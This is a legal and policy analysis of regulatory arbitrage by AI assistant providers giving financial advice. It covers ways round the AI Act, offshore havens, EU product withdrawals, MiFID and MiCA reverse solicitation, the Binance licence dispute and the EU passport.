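When compliance costs 3 million, the provider will comply once the chance of enforcement exceeds 15 per cent. When it costs 6 million, no level of enforcement will make the provider comply, because compliance costs more than the whole market is worth. If the chance of enforcement exceeds 25 per cent, the provider leaves. Doubling the number of inspectors in that situation would not make any provider comply, though it might still be right to drive out a dangerous one.

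The state must also be able to collect the penalty. If a small app has only 2 million euros within the state's reach, evading earns 5 − 2p million, which is 3 million even when enforcement is certain. Complying costs 3 million and leaves only 2 million, so the app never complies. Clearview's unpaid fines fit this case.

Arbitrage is a fourth choice. Suppose a restructuring costs 1 million euros and leaves a 5 per cent chance that a court will reject it and impose the full 20 million penalty. The provider earns 3 million, which is 5 million less 1 million for the restructuring and 1 million in expected penalties. That is more than the 2 million it would earn by complying at a cost of 3 million, or the 1 million it would earn by open evasion with a 20 per cent chance of enforcement. But when that chance is only 5 per cent, open evasion earns 4 million and the provider has no reason to restructure.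 Arbitrage therefore pays best where the state enforces its rules but has left a gap in them. A state that improves enforcement without closing the gaps should expect more arbitrage.

The example leaves out that misconduct in one country can hurt a company in another. In 2017 London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence, partly because Uber companies had used Greyball to evade regulators elsewhere. A court restored the licence in 2018, for a shorter period than usual, after Uber accepted closer oversight. Pollman says Uber lost its "social license", the public's acceptance of its business. She adds that the need for this acceptance constrains a company only if the public can see what it is doing. The constraint may therefore be weaker for AI assistants, which give advice in private, than for Uber, whose cars anyone could see.

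If governments tolerate differences between their rules, companies can exploit them, but if each government extends its own law abroad to prevent this, companies face the overlapping regimes that Reed and colleagues fear. *AI regulation* argues that governments will have to trade off the risks of arbitrage and fragmentation. Lancieri and colleagues expect most governments to protect their independence where it matters most to them and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They also warn that companies can capture a regulator by playing countries off against each other.

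### Lawful ways round the AI Act

Yew and colleagues searched the AI Act for gaps, much as security testers search software for weaknesses. They were looking for "avoision", an existing term for behaviour on the line between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. They counted a strategy only if it followed the letter of the Act, defeated its purpose and saved the company money. They cite estimates that compliance may cost up to 400,000 euros for some systems and models, and may add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. Fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover give companies a reason to stay within the letter of the law.

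Some of the strategies aim to escape the Act. A company could run its AI outside Europe, have a person there turn the output into a decision, and send only the decision to Europe. Others rely on exemptions. A company might describe commercial work as scientific research. The paper compares this to Japan, which long killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules. A company might also release a model under an open licence while holding back what others would need to use it. A company that cannot avoid the Act may still aim for a category with lighter rules. It could present an educational product, which might be high-risk, as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

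The argument about the human decision-maker looks weak, because Recital 22 gives almost the same arrangement as the reason for covering foreign companies. Yew and colleagues acknowledge this but think a company could still argue that the output was no longer the AI's. They also suggest that a tool offering advice people may ignore might not count as an AI system, since a person makes the final decision. That seems to conflict with the Act's definition, which expressly includes systems that produce recommendations.

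Moving servers has had mixed results elsewhere. Google argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not cover work done on its remote servers, but a court refused to dismiss the case because the photographs came from Illinois residents and an Illinois internet address. The paper's examples of exemptions and categories are more convincing because they depend on how a company describes its product, which is harder for outsiders to check than where its users are.

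The paper describes ways companies could avoid the Act, but it acknowledges that there was little documentation of companies doing so, and it often relies on comparisons with other fields. The high-risk rules have since been postponed to December 2027, which removes much of the immediate reason to try. The Madrid saver's assistant is not high-risk in any case, and its provider gains far more from the general-purpose label under licensing law, which the paper does not cover.

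### The forecast of offshore havens

Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst, predicted in June 2023 that effective AI regulation would produce an offshore AI industry resembling offshore finance. He imagined a firm whose home country forbids it to sell AI-written misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from an Irish firm and runs it in a Brazilian data centre, using data bought from a country with weak privacy rules. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. He reasoned that software companies should find such arrangements easier than shipowners do, since ships are huge and anyone can track them.

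More than three years later, there is little evidence of such havens. The best survey of the likely places is Cayman Finance's *The use and regulation of artificial intelligence offshore*, which two lawyers at the offshore law firm Harneys wrote in 2026. They knew of no offshore jurisdiction that had regulated AI comprehensively. That fits the forecast, since a haven needs few rules, but they describe no influx of AI companies, and the places they cover seem to be moving towards regulation. The Cayman Islands government aims to have a draft AI framework by mid-2027, and Bermuda's financial regulator published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025.

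The lawyers also warn that a regulated firm using AI to generate advice should check whether the activity falls under the investment business laws of the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands, so moving there would not necessarily free a provider from licensing. They report that Anguilla has profited from AI by selling internet addresses that end in ".ai", not through lax rules. These sales earned the island 39 million dollars in 2024, nearly a quarter of its revenue.

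Harneys advises clients in these islands and has an interest in making them sound respectable, so its failure to mention dubious AI companies is weak evidence that there are none. A company that used a haven to hide would also try to stay out of such surveys.

There are better reasons to doubt that the large providers will go offshore. A company cannot choose a country's AI rules separately from its courts, engineers and investors, a constraint that Pollman calls bundling. Most of the leading Western providers are already in the United States, which has no general federal licence for AI. Lancieri and colleagues say the US shift towards lighter rules in 2025 may encourage companies to move there, which they treat as an example of arbitrage. A provider that left California for the Cayman Islands would escape little regulation, and EU rules would still apply when it served users in Madrid.

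Nussbaum's forecast applies better to small operators. He expected models to shrink and spread to less careful organisations, and open-weight models have made that possible. Someone selling investment tips through an anonymous app could run such a model from almost anywhere and would benefit from being hard to find. For firms that want a respectable licence, the closer precedent is the retail trading firms that chose Cyprus as their EU home state.

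Companies have also used the prospect of havens to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and criticises the assumption behind it. It also describes the "wild west" image of Chinese AI development as largely a myth. There is a similar reason for caution in finance. Beylin (2020), in *Designing Regulation for Mobile Financial Markets*, observes that the scholarship recommending harmonised rules to address cross-border arbitrage is theoretical and rests on a claim about how readily financial institutions move.

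### Services that stay out of Europe

There is better evidence that AI companies withhold products from places with strict rules. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, it offered early access only to users outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributed the exclusion to local rules that require additional compliance measures. OpenAI announced the full launch on 23 July, for users in the United States only (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Notebookcheck (2026) confirmed that the feature was still blocked in the EU, Switzerland and the UK.

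European law cannot be the whole explanation, because the July launch also left out countries such as Japan and Brazil, whose residents had been eligible for the January test. Euronews reported that the link to medical records was for Americans only from the start. Connecting a chatbot to another country's hospitals takes technical work as well as legal advice.

*The health AI agent rush*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains the European part more precisely. Health products of this kind bundle stronger privacy protections with connections to medical records and fitness devices. Only the connections raise legal problems, because they can trigger the GDPR's special rules on health data, medical device law, and probably the AI Act's high-risk category. Because the two are bundled, the Madrid saver misses out on the protections as well. She can still ask ordinary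 ChatGPT about her heart drug, but she does not get the separate space OpenAI built for such conversations, where it promises not to use them to train its main models.

Other companies have delayed products in the EU and then released them. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU for about two months in 2023, after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information. Meta postponed its assistant in Europe in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' posts, and launched a limited version the following March. Apple held back most of its AI features from iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

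These companies had reason to exaggerate the role of regulation, since every delay puts pressure on European lawmakers, but the pattern is consistent enough to take seriously. Delays have been more common than permanent withdrawals, and companies have usually withheld a single feature or product while keeping their other services in Europe. In terms of the game, a company loses little by leaving when it can withdraw one feature at a time.

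These disputes concerned personal data, competition and, for ChatGPT Health, possibly medical devices, rather than licences to give advice. Rules on financial advice may partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic restricted account linking to Americans, but neither company has said so. Their ordinary assistants still answer questions about Luxembourg funds from users in Madrid, which suggests that providers either think the licensing rules don't cover these answers or consider p low.

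### The case for arbitrage, and the reply

Some scholars think arbitrage can do good. Riles points out that not every difference between legal systems is worth defending. If two countries' accounting practices differ only because of their history, and the difference obstructs trade between them, firms that find a way around it benefit both countries. Kristelia García's *Copyright Arbitrage* argues more narrowly that arbitrage may expose or correct a gap in regulation, though it may also defeat the law's aims. Georg Ringe, a professor of commercial law, argues that competition within set boundaries could help in designing financial regulation.

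The argument has some force for AI advice. Since most people in the UK do not use traditional financial advisers, an assistant outside the regulatory perimeter takes few clients from licensed firms and mostly serves people those firms found too expensive to advise. Regulators can also learn about unmet demand from its popularity. More people are asking whether Britain's boundary between guidance and advice is in the right place because millions have started putting their questions to software.

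Fleischer replies that arbitrage distorts competition between regulators, shifts the cost of regulation onto others and makes companies less accountable. He thinks the gains go mainly to people with wealth, good advice and political connections. In AI advice, the burden falls on firms such as the Manchester saver's bank, which pays for compliance while competing with an assistant whose provider does not. People who had no part in the arrangement can also bear the costs. Riles opens with the example of the American insurer AIG, whose London traders brought it close to collapse in 2008 while working largely beyond the reach of American insurance and finance regulators. American taxpayers supported it with 182 billion dollars.

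Arbitrage is also an unreliable way to correct bad rules, because competition improves a product when buyers can tell good from bad, and clients of advisers often cannot. An assistant that skips the suitability assessment will be quicker and cheaper than an adviser who carries one out, and people will prefer it whether the assessment was useless or the most valuable part of the adviser's work. Its success is therefore evidence that the rule is costly, but not much evidence that the rule is bad.

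The two sides may be closer than they look, because Riles holds that whether arbitrage is worth opposing depends on the rule being avoided. Suppose Spain required every investment adviser to keep an office in the country. If a provider lawfully avoided this requirement, the Madrid saver would lose very little beyond a Spanish address for complaints. But if it avoided the duty to ask how much she could afford to lose, she could end up with a fund that no licensed adviser would have been allowed to recommend to her.

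## Services the client asks for: reverse solicitation

A foreign company may be able to stay outside a country's licensing rules without restructuring if it can show that the client came to it. Lawyers call this reverse solicitation. Under EU investment law, a firm established outside the Union (a "third-country firm") may serve a client without a local licence if the client alone initiated the service. ESMA's *Final Report On the guidelines on reverse solicitation* (2024) explains that the matching rule on crypto-assets is meant to keep people in the Union free to use a foreign firm that they chose without any prompting from it. If the Madrid saver hears about a Zurich adviser from a friend and phones him, he can advise her without opening an office in Spain.

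Users start most conversations with an AI assistant, so the reverse solicitation exemption looks like a natural defence for a provider in California. Whether it works depends on details that regulators have so far settled only for brokers and crypto exchanges.

### Who has to start the service

MiFID lets each member state require a third-country firm to open a branch there before it serves retail clients, or clients who have asked to be treated as professionals. Article 42 lifts that requirement when a client requests the service "at its own exclusive initiative". The exemption covers the service she requested and any relationship specifically related to it, but not the firm's other business in her country.

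Article 61 of the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) of 2023 repeats the exemption. It matters more under MiCA because only companies with an EU registered office can get a crypto licence, so a foreign exchange that keeps its seat abroad has no other lawful way to serve people in the EU.

Under both laws, the fact that the client called first proves little if the firm's advertisement prompted the call. Solicitation by a subsidiary or anyone else acting for the firm has the same effect as solicitation by the firm.

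Some firms tried to avoid this in early 2021, just after Britain's post-Brexit transition ended. They added a clause to their terms of business, or a pop-up box marked "I agree", stating that the client had initiated every transaction. ESMA called such practices questionable in its *Reminder to firms of the MiFID II rules on 'reverse solicitation'* (2021). It cited MiFID's preamble, under which a service does not count as the client's own initiative if the firm solicited her or advertised in the Union, and added that no clause or disclaimer changes this. ESMA later took the same position on crypto.

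A tick-box is poor evidence that the client took the initiative, because the firm writes the statement and the client must accept it to get the service. If it were enough, any foreign firm could avoid the licence by adding a pop-up. ESMA also warns that people who use unauthorised firms may lose protections such as the compensation scheme, which the client probably didn't realise when she ticked the box. Records are more useful to the firm, since ESMA expects crypto firms to be able to show who took the initiative, including for each new product.

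### What counts as solicitation

ESMA's crypto guidelines are much more detailed than its public guidance on MiFID. National authorities must make every effort to comply with the guidelines, but the guidelines apply only to MiCA. ESMA said that the MiCA and MiFID exemptions follow the same principles and that it would deal with MiFID separately if necessary. Using the crypto guidelines for investment advice is therefore an argument by analogy, though probably the best one available.

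Many of the 35 respondents to ESMA's consultation wanted a narrow definition of solicitation. Some argued that only direct offers to individuals or selected groups should count, and that a banner or a website should not. ESMA refused, because Article 61 covers any solicitation, promotion or advertising in the Union, whatever the medium. Even a brand advertisement that mentions no product can count. If a non-EU exchange sponsors an international sporting competition in which EU teams play, ESMA's view is that it loses the exemption.

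ESMA, however, does not want to catch promotions that reach the Union by accident, so the firm must intend to reach potential clients there, or at least know that its marketing is very likely to reach a significant number of them. This test is broader than the one in *Pammer*, where the trader had to be minded to do business with consumers in the country concerned.

The examples below come from the guidelines. ESMA adds that authorities should consider all the facts, so each answer is a likely one.

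| What a foreign crypto firm does | Solicitation in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Has a Spanish website because it comes from a Spanish-speaking country outside the EU | Not on that fact alone |
| Tunes that website to rank high in searches made in Spain | Yes |
| Pays an influencer in the EU to promote it | Yes |
| Receives a good review that it did not know about or encourage | No |
| Runs a purely educational course on the technology | No |
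| Puts a link to its own website in the course materials | Yes |
| Answers a question about unregulated services by marketing its crypto services | Yes |

A firm that is unsure can refuse new EU accounts, block EU IP addresses and keep its app out of European app stores.

### What the firm may offer next

Once a client has asked for a service, Article 61 lets the firm market other services of the same type to her. ESMA reads this permission narrowly. If a client contacts a firm to buy one crypto-asset, the firm may offer her similar ones at that point, but a month later it may not offer her even the same asset again. ESMA's examples include a phone notification sent two days after a purchase that shows trending assets of other types, and one sent two months after that urges the client to trade more. ESMA would probably count both as solicitation.

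"Same type" also has a narrow meaning. Electronic tokens tied to different currencies count as different types, and an asset that is easy to sell is a different type from one that is not. A firm also may not respond to a request for one service by offering a package of several.

Respondents objected that the law contains no time limit. ESMA replied that after a while nobody can say the client is still the one who started the contact. That is a sensible description of how people behave, but it leaves very little of the permission the legislature chose to grant, and a court might read that permission more generously. The limit applies only to marketing, so a continuing service the client requested, such as storing her assets, can go on indefinitely.

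Under Article 42 of MiFID, a firm similarly cannot treat a client's first request as permission to market new categories of investment or service. The Zurich adviser could compare the Luxembourg fund with a similar one while the saver is on the phone, but he could not call her two months later to suggest options trading.

### Britain's exclusion and the rule for foreign banks

Britain is more open than the EU. Article 72 of its 2001 Regulated Activities Order, known as the overseas persons exclusion, lets a foreign firm advise British clients without authorisation if the advice follows a "legitimate approach" and the firm does not carry on such business from a permanent place in the United Kingdom. The client may make the approach unprompted, as in the EU, but the firm may also invite the approach or make it, if it obeys Britain's restriction on financial promotions.

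That restriction stops a business from inviting people to invest unless it is authorised, an authorised firm has approved the invitation, or an exemption applies. Several exemptions cover professional or wealthy investors, so the exclusion is most useful in wholesale markets, but it could still matter in the Manchester saver's case. A television advertisement that shows an assistant planning a holiday doesn't invite anyone to invest, so it probably breaks no promotion rule. The California company could then rely on the exclusion in Britain, although the same advertisement might disqualify it from the exemption in Spain.

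The provider would still have to consider its answer to the client, because "yes, move your money into this fund" may also be a financial promotion. British law exempts some real-time conversations that a customer requests from an overseas firm. A chat is an interactive dialogue, which favours the exemption. However, chats normally leave a lasting record that the customer can consult later, and the law treats such a record as a sign that a communication is not real-time.

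From 11 January 2027, Article 21c of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive will require foreign banks to have a branch to take deposits, lend or give guarantees, with a similar exemption for services the client asks for. A bank will not need a branch if the client approached it on their own exclusive initiative, if the client is another bank, or if the client and the bank belong to the same group. Existing rights under contracts signed before 11 July 2026 are preserved. The requirement does not cover MiFID investment services, or deposits and loans that accompany them, so it would not apply to an assistant's advice on a fund.

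| Rule | Who may make the first approach | What the firm may offer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MiFID, Article 42 (investment services) | Client only | No new categories of product or service |
| MiCA, Article 61 (crypto-assets) | Client only | Same type; on ESMA's reading, only as part of the original transaction |
| Capital Requirements Directive, Article 21c (core banking) | Client only, apart from services to banks and within groups | Necessary or closely related services, even later |
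| UK overseas persons exclusion | Either side, if the firm obeys the promotion rules | No separate limit |

### Binance after 1 July

The largest test of the EU exemption so far came from Binance, the world's biggest crypto exchange. Under MiCA, firms already operating under older national rules had until 1 July 2026 to obtain a licence. Binance applied in Greece but withdrew its application on 24 June, when it expected a refusal. Howcroft, O'Donnell and Canepa report in *Binance vows to stay in Europe despite licence setback* that officials in Greece, Ireland and Latvia had been concerned about its past money-laundering penalties, complex structure and attitude to risk. Gillian Lynch, its head of Europe, told them that "Binance is not leaving Europe."

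In April, ESMA reminded companies in its *Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA* (2026) that firms from outside the EU may serve EU investors only under the "narrow exception" of reverse solicitation. On 23 June, ESMA (2026) told unauthorised firms to stop accepting EU clients immediately and to provide only the services existing clients needed to sell or move their assets. Belgium's financial regulator, the FSMA (2026), wrote on 3 July that it uses ESMA's guidelines to detect misuse of the exemption.

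Binance publicly proposed a partial withdrawal. O'Donoghue reports in *Binance prepares to suspend services across the EU* that it emailed customers in France, Italy, Poland and Spain to say it would accept no new registrations, deposits or spot orders (orders to buy or sell at once) from 1 July. Customers did not have to take out their money by that date, and Binance would look for a licence in another member state.

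*Binance Still Onboarding EU Users Seven Weeks After MiCA Deadline* (Castro, 2026) reports that in August journalists at the news site Sandmark opened fully verified Binance accounts in two EU countries and deposited crypto into one. No test produced a warning about Binance's missing licence. When they tried from an American address, Binance sent them to its US site and blocked deposits and trading, so it evidently could turn away a country's residents. Binance told Sandmark that availability in Europe varied with the jurisdiction, the service and the user, but did not explain the new accounts.

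On 1 October, Euronews' *EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that regulators were questioning Binance's use of a narrow legal exemption to keep serving EU customers. The exemption must have been reverse solicitation, the only one in MiCA designed for foreign firms. Binance replied that it was working towards authorisation, and ESMA said that enforcement was a matter for national authorities.

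The defence had two obvious problems. Binance had operated openly in several member states until then, so many of its customers presumably came through ordinary marketing, and a firm can't treat a client it recruited in 2023 as one who approached it unprompted in 2026. Companies established in the Union also can't use the exemption. Since January, Binance has provided its main services through three companies in Abu Dhabi, which could at least claim to be third-country firms, but Castro found that its terms for a Belgian customer named a Polish company, which the exemption doesn't cover.

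The dispute is only partly resolved. *Binance France Sets Dec. 31 Closure Date for Affected Accounts* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed that French customers' affected accounts will close on 31 December. *Binance Francia cierra cuentas tras quedarse sin licencia MiCA* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Binance France also planned to charge a monthly fee of 0.025 per cent on remaining balances from 29 November, but Maldonado found no equivalent information for customers in Spain. No court or regulator appears to have published a decision on whether the exemption applied.

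The four-month argument over Binance suggests that the exemption is harder to enforce than to define. As of 20 August, ESMA's list of firms that regulators had flagged for unauthorised crypto services had 167 entries, 164 of them from Italy, and Binance was not among them. Bitpanda, an Austrian competitor of Binance with an interest in stricter enforcement, says supervisors struggle to apply the idea of solicitation to app stores, affiliates and influencers. Some national authorities have also complained about the exemption. Harneys reports that they want EU crypto firms to execute orders only on platforms that meet MiCA's rules or equivalent ones, partly because foreign platforms may be reaching many EU investors indirectly.

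### The argument for an AI assistant

The provider of the Madrid saver's assistant could adapt the exemption as follows.

1. The saver opened the chat and asked about the Luxembourg fund.
2. The provider had not advertised investment services in Spain.
3. The assistant answered only what she asked.
4. The service therefore began at her own exclusive initiative, and Article 42 removes the need for a Spanish licence.

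The provider would need the reverse solicitation argument only if a court had already found that the answer was investment advice, that the company was in the business of giving it, and that Spanish law applied.

Many large providers could not use reverse solicitation, because it is open only to third-country firms. OpenAI, for example, contracts with users in the EU through an Irish company. An Irish subsidiary gives such a provider one lead regulator for data protection, but it also makes the provider an EU firm, which needs a MiFID licence to give investment advice. The Berlin firm with the savings app cannot use reverse solicitation either, because it is also an EU firm. The California company in the saver's case has only rented servers in Ireland, so it still meets the third-country condition.

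### Advertising an assistant that answers everything

The provider will probably have advertised in Spain, but what it advertised matters. MiFID's preamble refers to a firm that solicits clients or promotes investment services. A poster of an assistant planning a holiday promotes no investment service, and the provider could say that it sought users rather than investment clients.

ESMA rejected a similar argument from crypto firms because it thought excluding brand advertising would create an easy loophole. But people associate a crypto exchange's brand with crypto trading, whereas an assistant's brand covers answers on every subject. The narrower reading therefore seems right for advertising that never mentions money. Under the broader reading, an assistant's advertisement about recipes could count as soliciting investment clients.

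Providers do mention financial uses, though. When OpenAI announced its finance feature for Americans, it also said how many people already ask ChatGPT financial questions. That figure described the ordinary assistant, which Spaniards can use, and anyone in Spain could read the announcement. ESMA counts press releases as a means of solicitation, but one announcement aimed at Americans would be weak evidence of soliciting clients in Spain, particularly since it included a caution about professional advice. A Spanish page on how to use the assistant to invest savings would be much stronger evidence.

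ESMA considers a website in an EU language other than English to be another likely sign of solicitation if nothing outside the Union explains the choice of language. The California company can explain Spanish by pointing to its American customers, but a Danish app would be harder to explain. ESMA's example also includes websites with built-in translation tools. Read literally, that would cover every assistant, so a supervisor would again do better to look at what the company chose to translate than at what its model can write.

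### Who raised the subject

Whether the assistant only answered questions depends on how the provider designed it. Suppose a saver asks how to budget for a new kitchen. The assistant works out the sums and adds, "Would you like me to suggest a fund for the rest of your savings?" She types yes. The transcript shows that she requested the suggestion, but the provider's software offered it first. This is close to ESMA's example of a firm that receives a question about unregulated services and uses its reply to market regulated ones.

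Suggestions within an investment conversation are easier to defend. If she asks about the Luxembourg fund and the assistant mentions a cheaper fund of the same kind, it is doing only what the Zurich adviser could do by telephone. If it then suggests crypto-assets or offers to review her pension, it has moved to a different product or service.

An assistant with memory can bring up a client's earlier request months later. In May the saver might ask for help with a letter to her landlord, and the assistant, remembering the fund from March, might add that it has fallen and that she should consider selling. Under ESMA's crypto standard, that is an unprompted offer of a further service, made long after the original request. If she asks in May whether to sell, she has made a new request on her own initiative, and the assistant is only using its memory to answer it.

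The same reasoning applies to notifications. A message inviting her to review her investments after a bad week on the markets resembles ESMA's examples of push notifications. A report on the fund every Monday is different if she set it up, because it is part of a continuing service she requested.

Chat logs make these distinctions easier to apply than they were with telephone advisers, since the log normally shows who first mentioned the fund. Either side could use it as evidence. The provider could also easily make the claim true by instructing the assistant not to volunteer investment suggestions to users in the EU. But the log does not show why she signed up, and the provider cannot undo an advertisement she saw a year earlier.

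### Paid placement

If the Luxembourg fund's manager paid the provider for each recommendation, the assistant would be promoting the fund on the manager's behalf as well as answering the saver's question. Under ESMA's crypto guidelines, payment is a strong sign that one person is soliciting for another, even without a written contract.

A second company could therefore lose its exemption by paying to appear in the assistant's answers. If a Zurich adviser does this and the saver then contacts him, he has solicited her through the assistant, just as he would have through an influencer. An unpaid recommendation is more like an independent review, which does not count against a firm that did not know about it, encourage it or help with it.

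In an intermediate case, a foreign adviser might rewrite its website so that assistants are more likely to recommend it to people in Spain. ESMA already treats search-engine optimization aimed at a particular member state as solicitation, and the same reasoning seems to apply when the adviser targets an assistant's answers.

### When the user's agent chooses the adviser

An AI agent makes it harder to tell whether the client took the initiative. The saver might tell her agent, "Find someone good to manage my 40,000 euros", and the agent might compare firms and send her details to an adviser in Zurich. She started the search, but she did not choose Switzerland and may never have heard of the firm.

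The adviser has a reasonable case that the reverse solicitation exemption applies. He did nothing to attract the client, and if her lawyer had made the same enquiries instead of her AI agent, few people would doubt that the initiative was hers. The case is weaker if the agent's provider has a referral agreement with the adviser, because the agent would then be promoting him as well as representing her. He may also be unable to tell whether the provider put his firm on a preferred list for some other reason.

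The exemption's purpose is a second reason for doubt. ESMA describes it as protecting clients who choose a foreign firm. Its advisory group of market participants and consumers, the Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, went further and described the client as renouncing MiCA's protection when she asks for a specific product. An agent that picks a foreign adviser without telling her has given up that protection for her. As a simple safeguard, the agent could name the firm, explain that it has no Spanish licence, and ask her to confirm. This would be better than a tick-box because she would be making a real choice while she could still refuse, but it would not cure solicitation that had already taken place.

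The same objection applies to AI assistants. A person who phones a firm in Zurich knows that it is Swiss, but many young investors in the FCA's survey thought that an assistant's financial answers were regulated. Someone who believes this does not knowingly give up any regulatory protection by opening a chat.

ESMA refused to cap the number of reverse-solicited transactions, but said that a large number may indicate a breach. Thousands of clients in one country who all claim to have approached a broker unprompted are suspicious, but an AI assistant or popular agent could have that many genuine requests because users raise the subject themselves. Supervisors would then lose one of their more practical warning signs, and an exemption that ESMA describes as very narrow could cover much of a country's investment advice.

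### What regulators have decided about AI

No regulator in the EU or Britain appears to have ruled on whether a conversation with a general-purpose assistant can qualify as reverse solicitation. ESMA's 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services covers licensed firms that use AI. Its 2025 warning to consumers about public AI tools did not consider whether the providers could rely on Article 42. The crypto guidelines are meant to be technology-neutral, so they should cover an exchange that solicits clients through a chatbot, though none of their examples involves a chatbot.

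The FCA has not needed to decide this question, because it holds that general-purpose assistants do not give regulated advice. If the review that Mills recommended led it to change that view, a provider that does not advise from a place of business in Britain could argue that the overseas persons exclusion lets it continue without a licence, whereas a British company offering the same assistant could not.

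The first EU decision on reverse solicitation in AI advice is more likely to come from a dispute about a small foreign investment app than from one about ChatGPT. The provider of an app built for savers could hardly deny that it gives investment advice, so it would have to rely on the reverse solicitation exemption. If the provider had no European company, a court would have to decide whether a user who found the app through a search, or through another company's assistant, came at her own exclusive initiative.

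## Licensed in one state, active in many: the European passport

A provider that wants Spanish clients, and cannot plausibly say that they all came to it unprompted, needs a licence. An investment firm licensed in any EU member state may use that one licence to serve clients in all the others, and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, under a right called the passport. Only firms established in one of these thirty countries have this right, so the California company would have to set up a European subsidiary and get it licensed. The EU has a separate route for outside firms, called equivalence, but it does not cover services to ordinary savers.

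The passport lets firms operate in several countries without overlapping national licences. It also lets them choose their supervisor, which makes it the most convenient route in EU law to regulatory arbitrage between countries.

### From Berlin to Madrid

If the Berlin firm decides to get a licence for its savings app, it applies to BaFin, the German financial regulator, which has six months to decide once the application is complete. BaFin examines the firm's owners, managers, organisation and capital, which must be at least 75,000 euros for a firm that gives advice and holds no client money. These requirements come from MiFID and related EU laws, so they would be much the same in Cyprus or Lithuania. Germany also has a lighter trade licence for people who only advise on and sell funds. MiFID allows such national licences, but they don't include the European passport.

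To serve clients in Spain, the firm tells BaFin which services it plans to offer there. BaFin has a month to forward the notice to the Spanish regulator, the CNMV, and the firm may then begin. The CNMV cannot refuse. Spain may not add its own requirements on matters that MiFID covers, and the firm does not need an office in Spain.

| Question about the Berlin firm | Who decides |
|---|---|
| May it give investment advice at all? | Germany |
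| Does it treat Spanish clients properly when it serves them from Berlin? | Germany |
| If it opens a branch in Madrid, does the branch treat clients properly? | Spain |
| May any firm market a particular risky product in Spain? | Spain |
| Must the firm stop taking Spanish business in an emergency? | Spain, if German measures have failed |

The emergency power in the last row is deliberately slow. If the CNMV has clear and demonstrable grounds to believe the app is breaking the rules, it must first refer the matter to BaFin. It may act itself only if BaFin's measures prove inadequate and the firm keeps behaving in a way that clearly harms Spanish investors or markets. It can then bar the firm from new business in Spain, and must inform the European Commission and ESMA. The power over products is broader because it binds every firm selling the product in the country, whatever its home state.

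Under MiFID's preamble, a home regulator should also refuse or withdraw a licence if the firm has clearly chosen that country to escape stricter standards in another, where it does most of its business. This rule against arbitrage is hard to apply because the written standards are nearly the same everywhere. A firm that prefers one regulator's habits to another's can therefore argue that it hasn't escaped stricter standards.

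### What a Spaniard has to rely on

The Madrid saver would depend on German officials she has never heard of, who answer to another country's parliament. This is reasonable if several conditions are met. The two countries need common rules, since otherwise firms will pick the weaker set. The home regulator needs enough staff and expertise to supervise what its firms do abroad. It also needs a reason to protect foreign clients, because the home state gets the firm's fees, taxes and jobs while clients abroad bear the losses. And if something goes wrong, the client must be able to complain in a language she knows.

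PwC's *ESMA Review on the Supervision of Cross-Border Investment Services in the EU*, which summarizes ESMA's work on the subject, describes a supervisory gap because home authorities are mainly responsible for conduct, while the harm often arises in the host state. The size of the gap depends on the countries involved.

### Ten million clients

According to ESMA's *Report On the 2024 Cross-border provision of investment services to retail clients* (2025), 370 firms served about 10.5 million retail clients in other countries in 2024. That was 32 per cent more clients than a year earlier, served by slightly fewer firms. The count leaves out branches and a firm's clients in any host state where it had 50 or fewer. It also counts a person twice if she uses two foreign firms.

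| Home state | Firms | Clients abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | 79 | 3.6 million |
| Lithuania | not given | 2.6 million |
| Germany | 47 | 2.0 million |
| Ireland | 8 | 0.9 million |
| All 30 countries | 370 | 10.5 million |

Investment firms in Cyprus, which has about a million inhabitants, have more than three foreign clients for every resident. Investment International's *Cross-border retail clients soar 39% in Europe as number of firms falls* reports that Lithuanian firms had 500 clients abroad in 2022 and 2.5 million in 2024, and that ESMA attributes the increase to a single company. About 1.4 million of the clients ESMA counted live in Spain.

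Complaints have grown faster than the number of clients. ESMA recorded about 5,700 complaints in 2022 and 10,968 in 2024. These numbers are a poor guide to which home state has the worst firms, because firms report the complaints themselves and interpret the word "complaint" differently. One German firm accounted for 3,179 complaints. Cypriot firms received 1,103, or about 31 per 100,000 clients, compared with an average of 104.

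Clients complained mainly about administration, customer service and faulty technology. Only 52 complaints concerned an unsuitable or inappropriate product. Many of these clients were buying shares without advice, so the suitability duty did not apply. Even so, the figure fits Llewellyn's point about credence goods, since clients notice a frozen app sooner than a bad recommendation. Supervisors who wait for complaints before examining advice may therefore discover bad advice late.

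### Contracts for difference from Cyprus

Cyprus became the EU home of retail brokers that sell contracts for difference (CFDs). A CFD is a bet on the price of something, such as a currency or a share, that the client never owns. If the price moves her way, the broker pays her the difference, and otherwise she pays the broker. Most clients bet with leverage, putting down only a fraction of the sum at stake. Before 2018 some brokers offered leverage of 500 to 1, so that a deposit of 200 euros controlled a position of 100,000 euros and a price fall of 0.2 per cent could wipe out the deposit. Some brokers take the other side of their clients' bets and so profit when the clients lose.

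In 2017 Cyprus's regulator, CySEC, examined accounts at 18 large CFD providers and found that 76 per cent of the accounts had lost money over eight months, with an average loss of 1,600 euros per account. ESMA put the range across national regulators' studies at 74 to 89 per cent of retail accounts. In 2018 ESMA capped leverage across the EU at between 30 to 1 and 2 to 1, depending on the asset. It also limited clients' losses to the money in their account and required providers to publish the share of their clients who lose money. National regulators later made these measures permanent.

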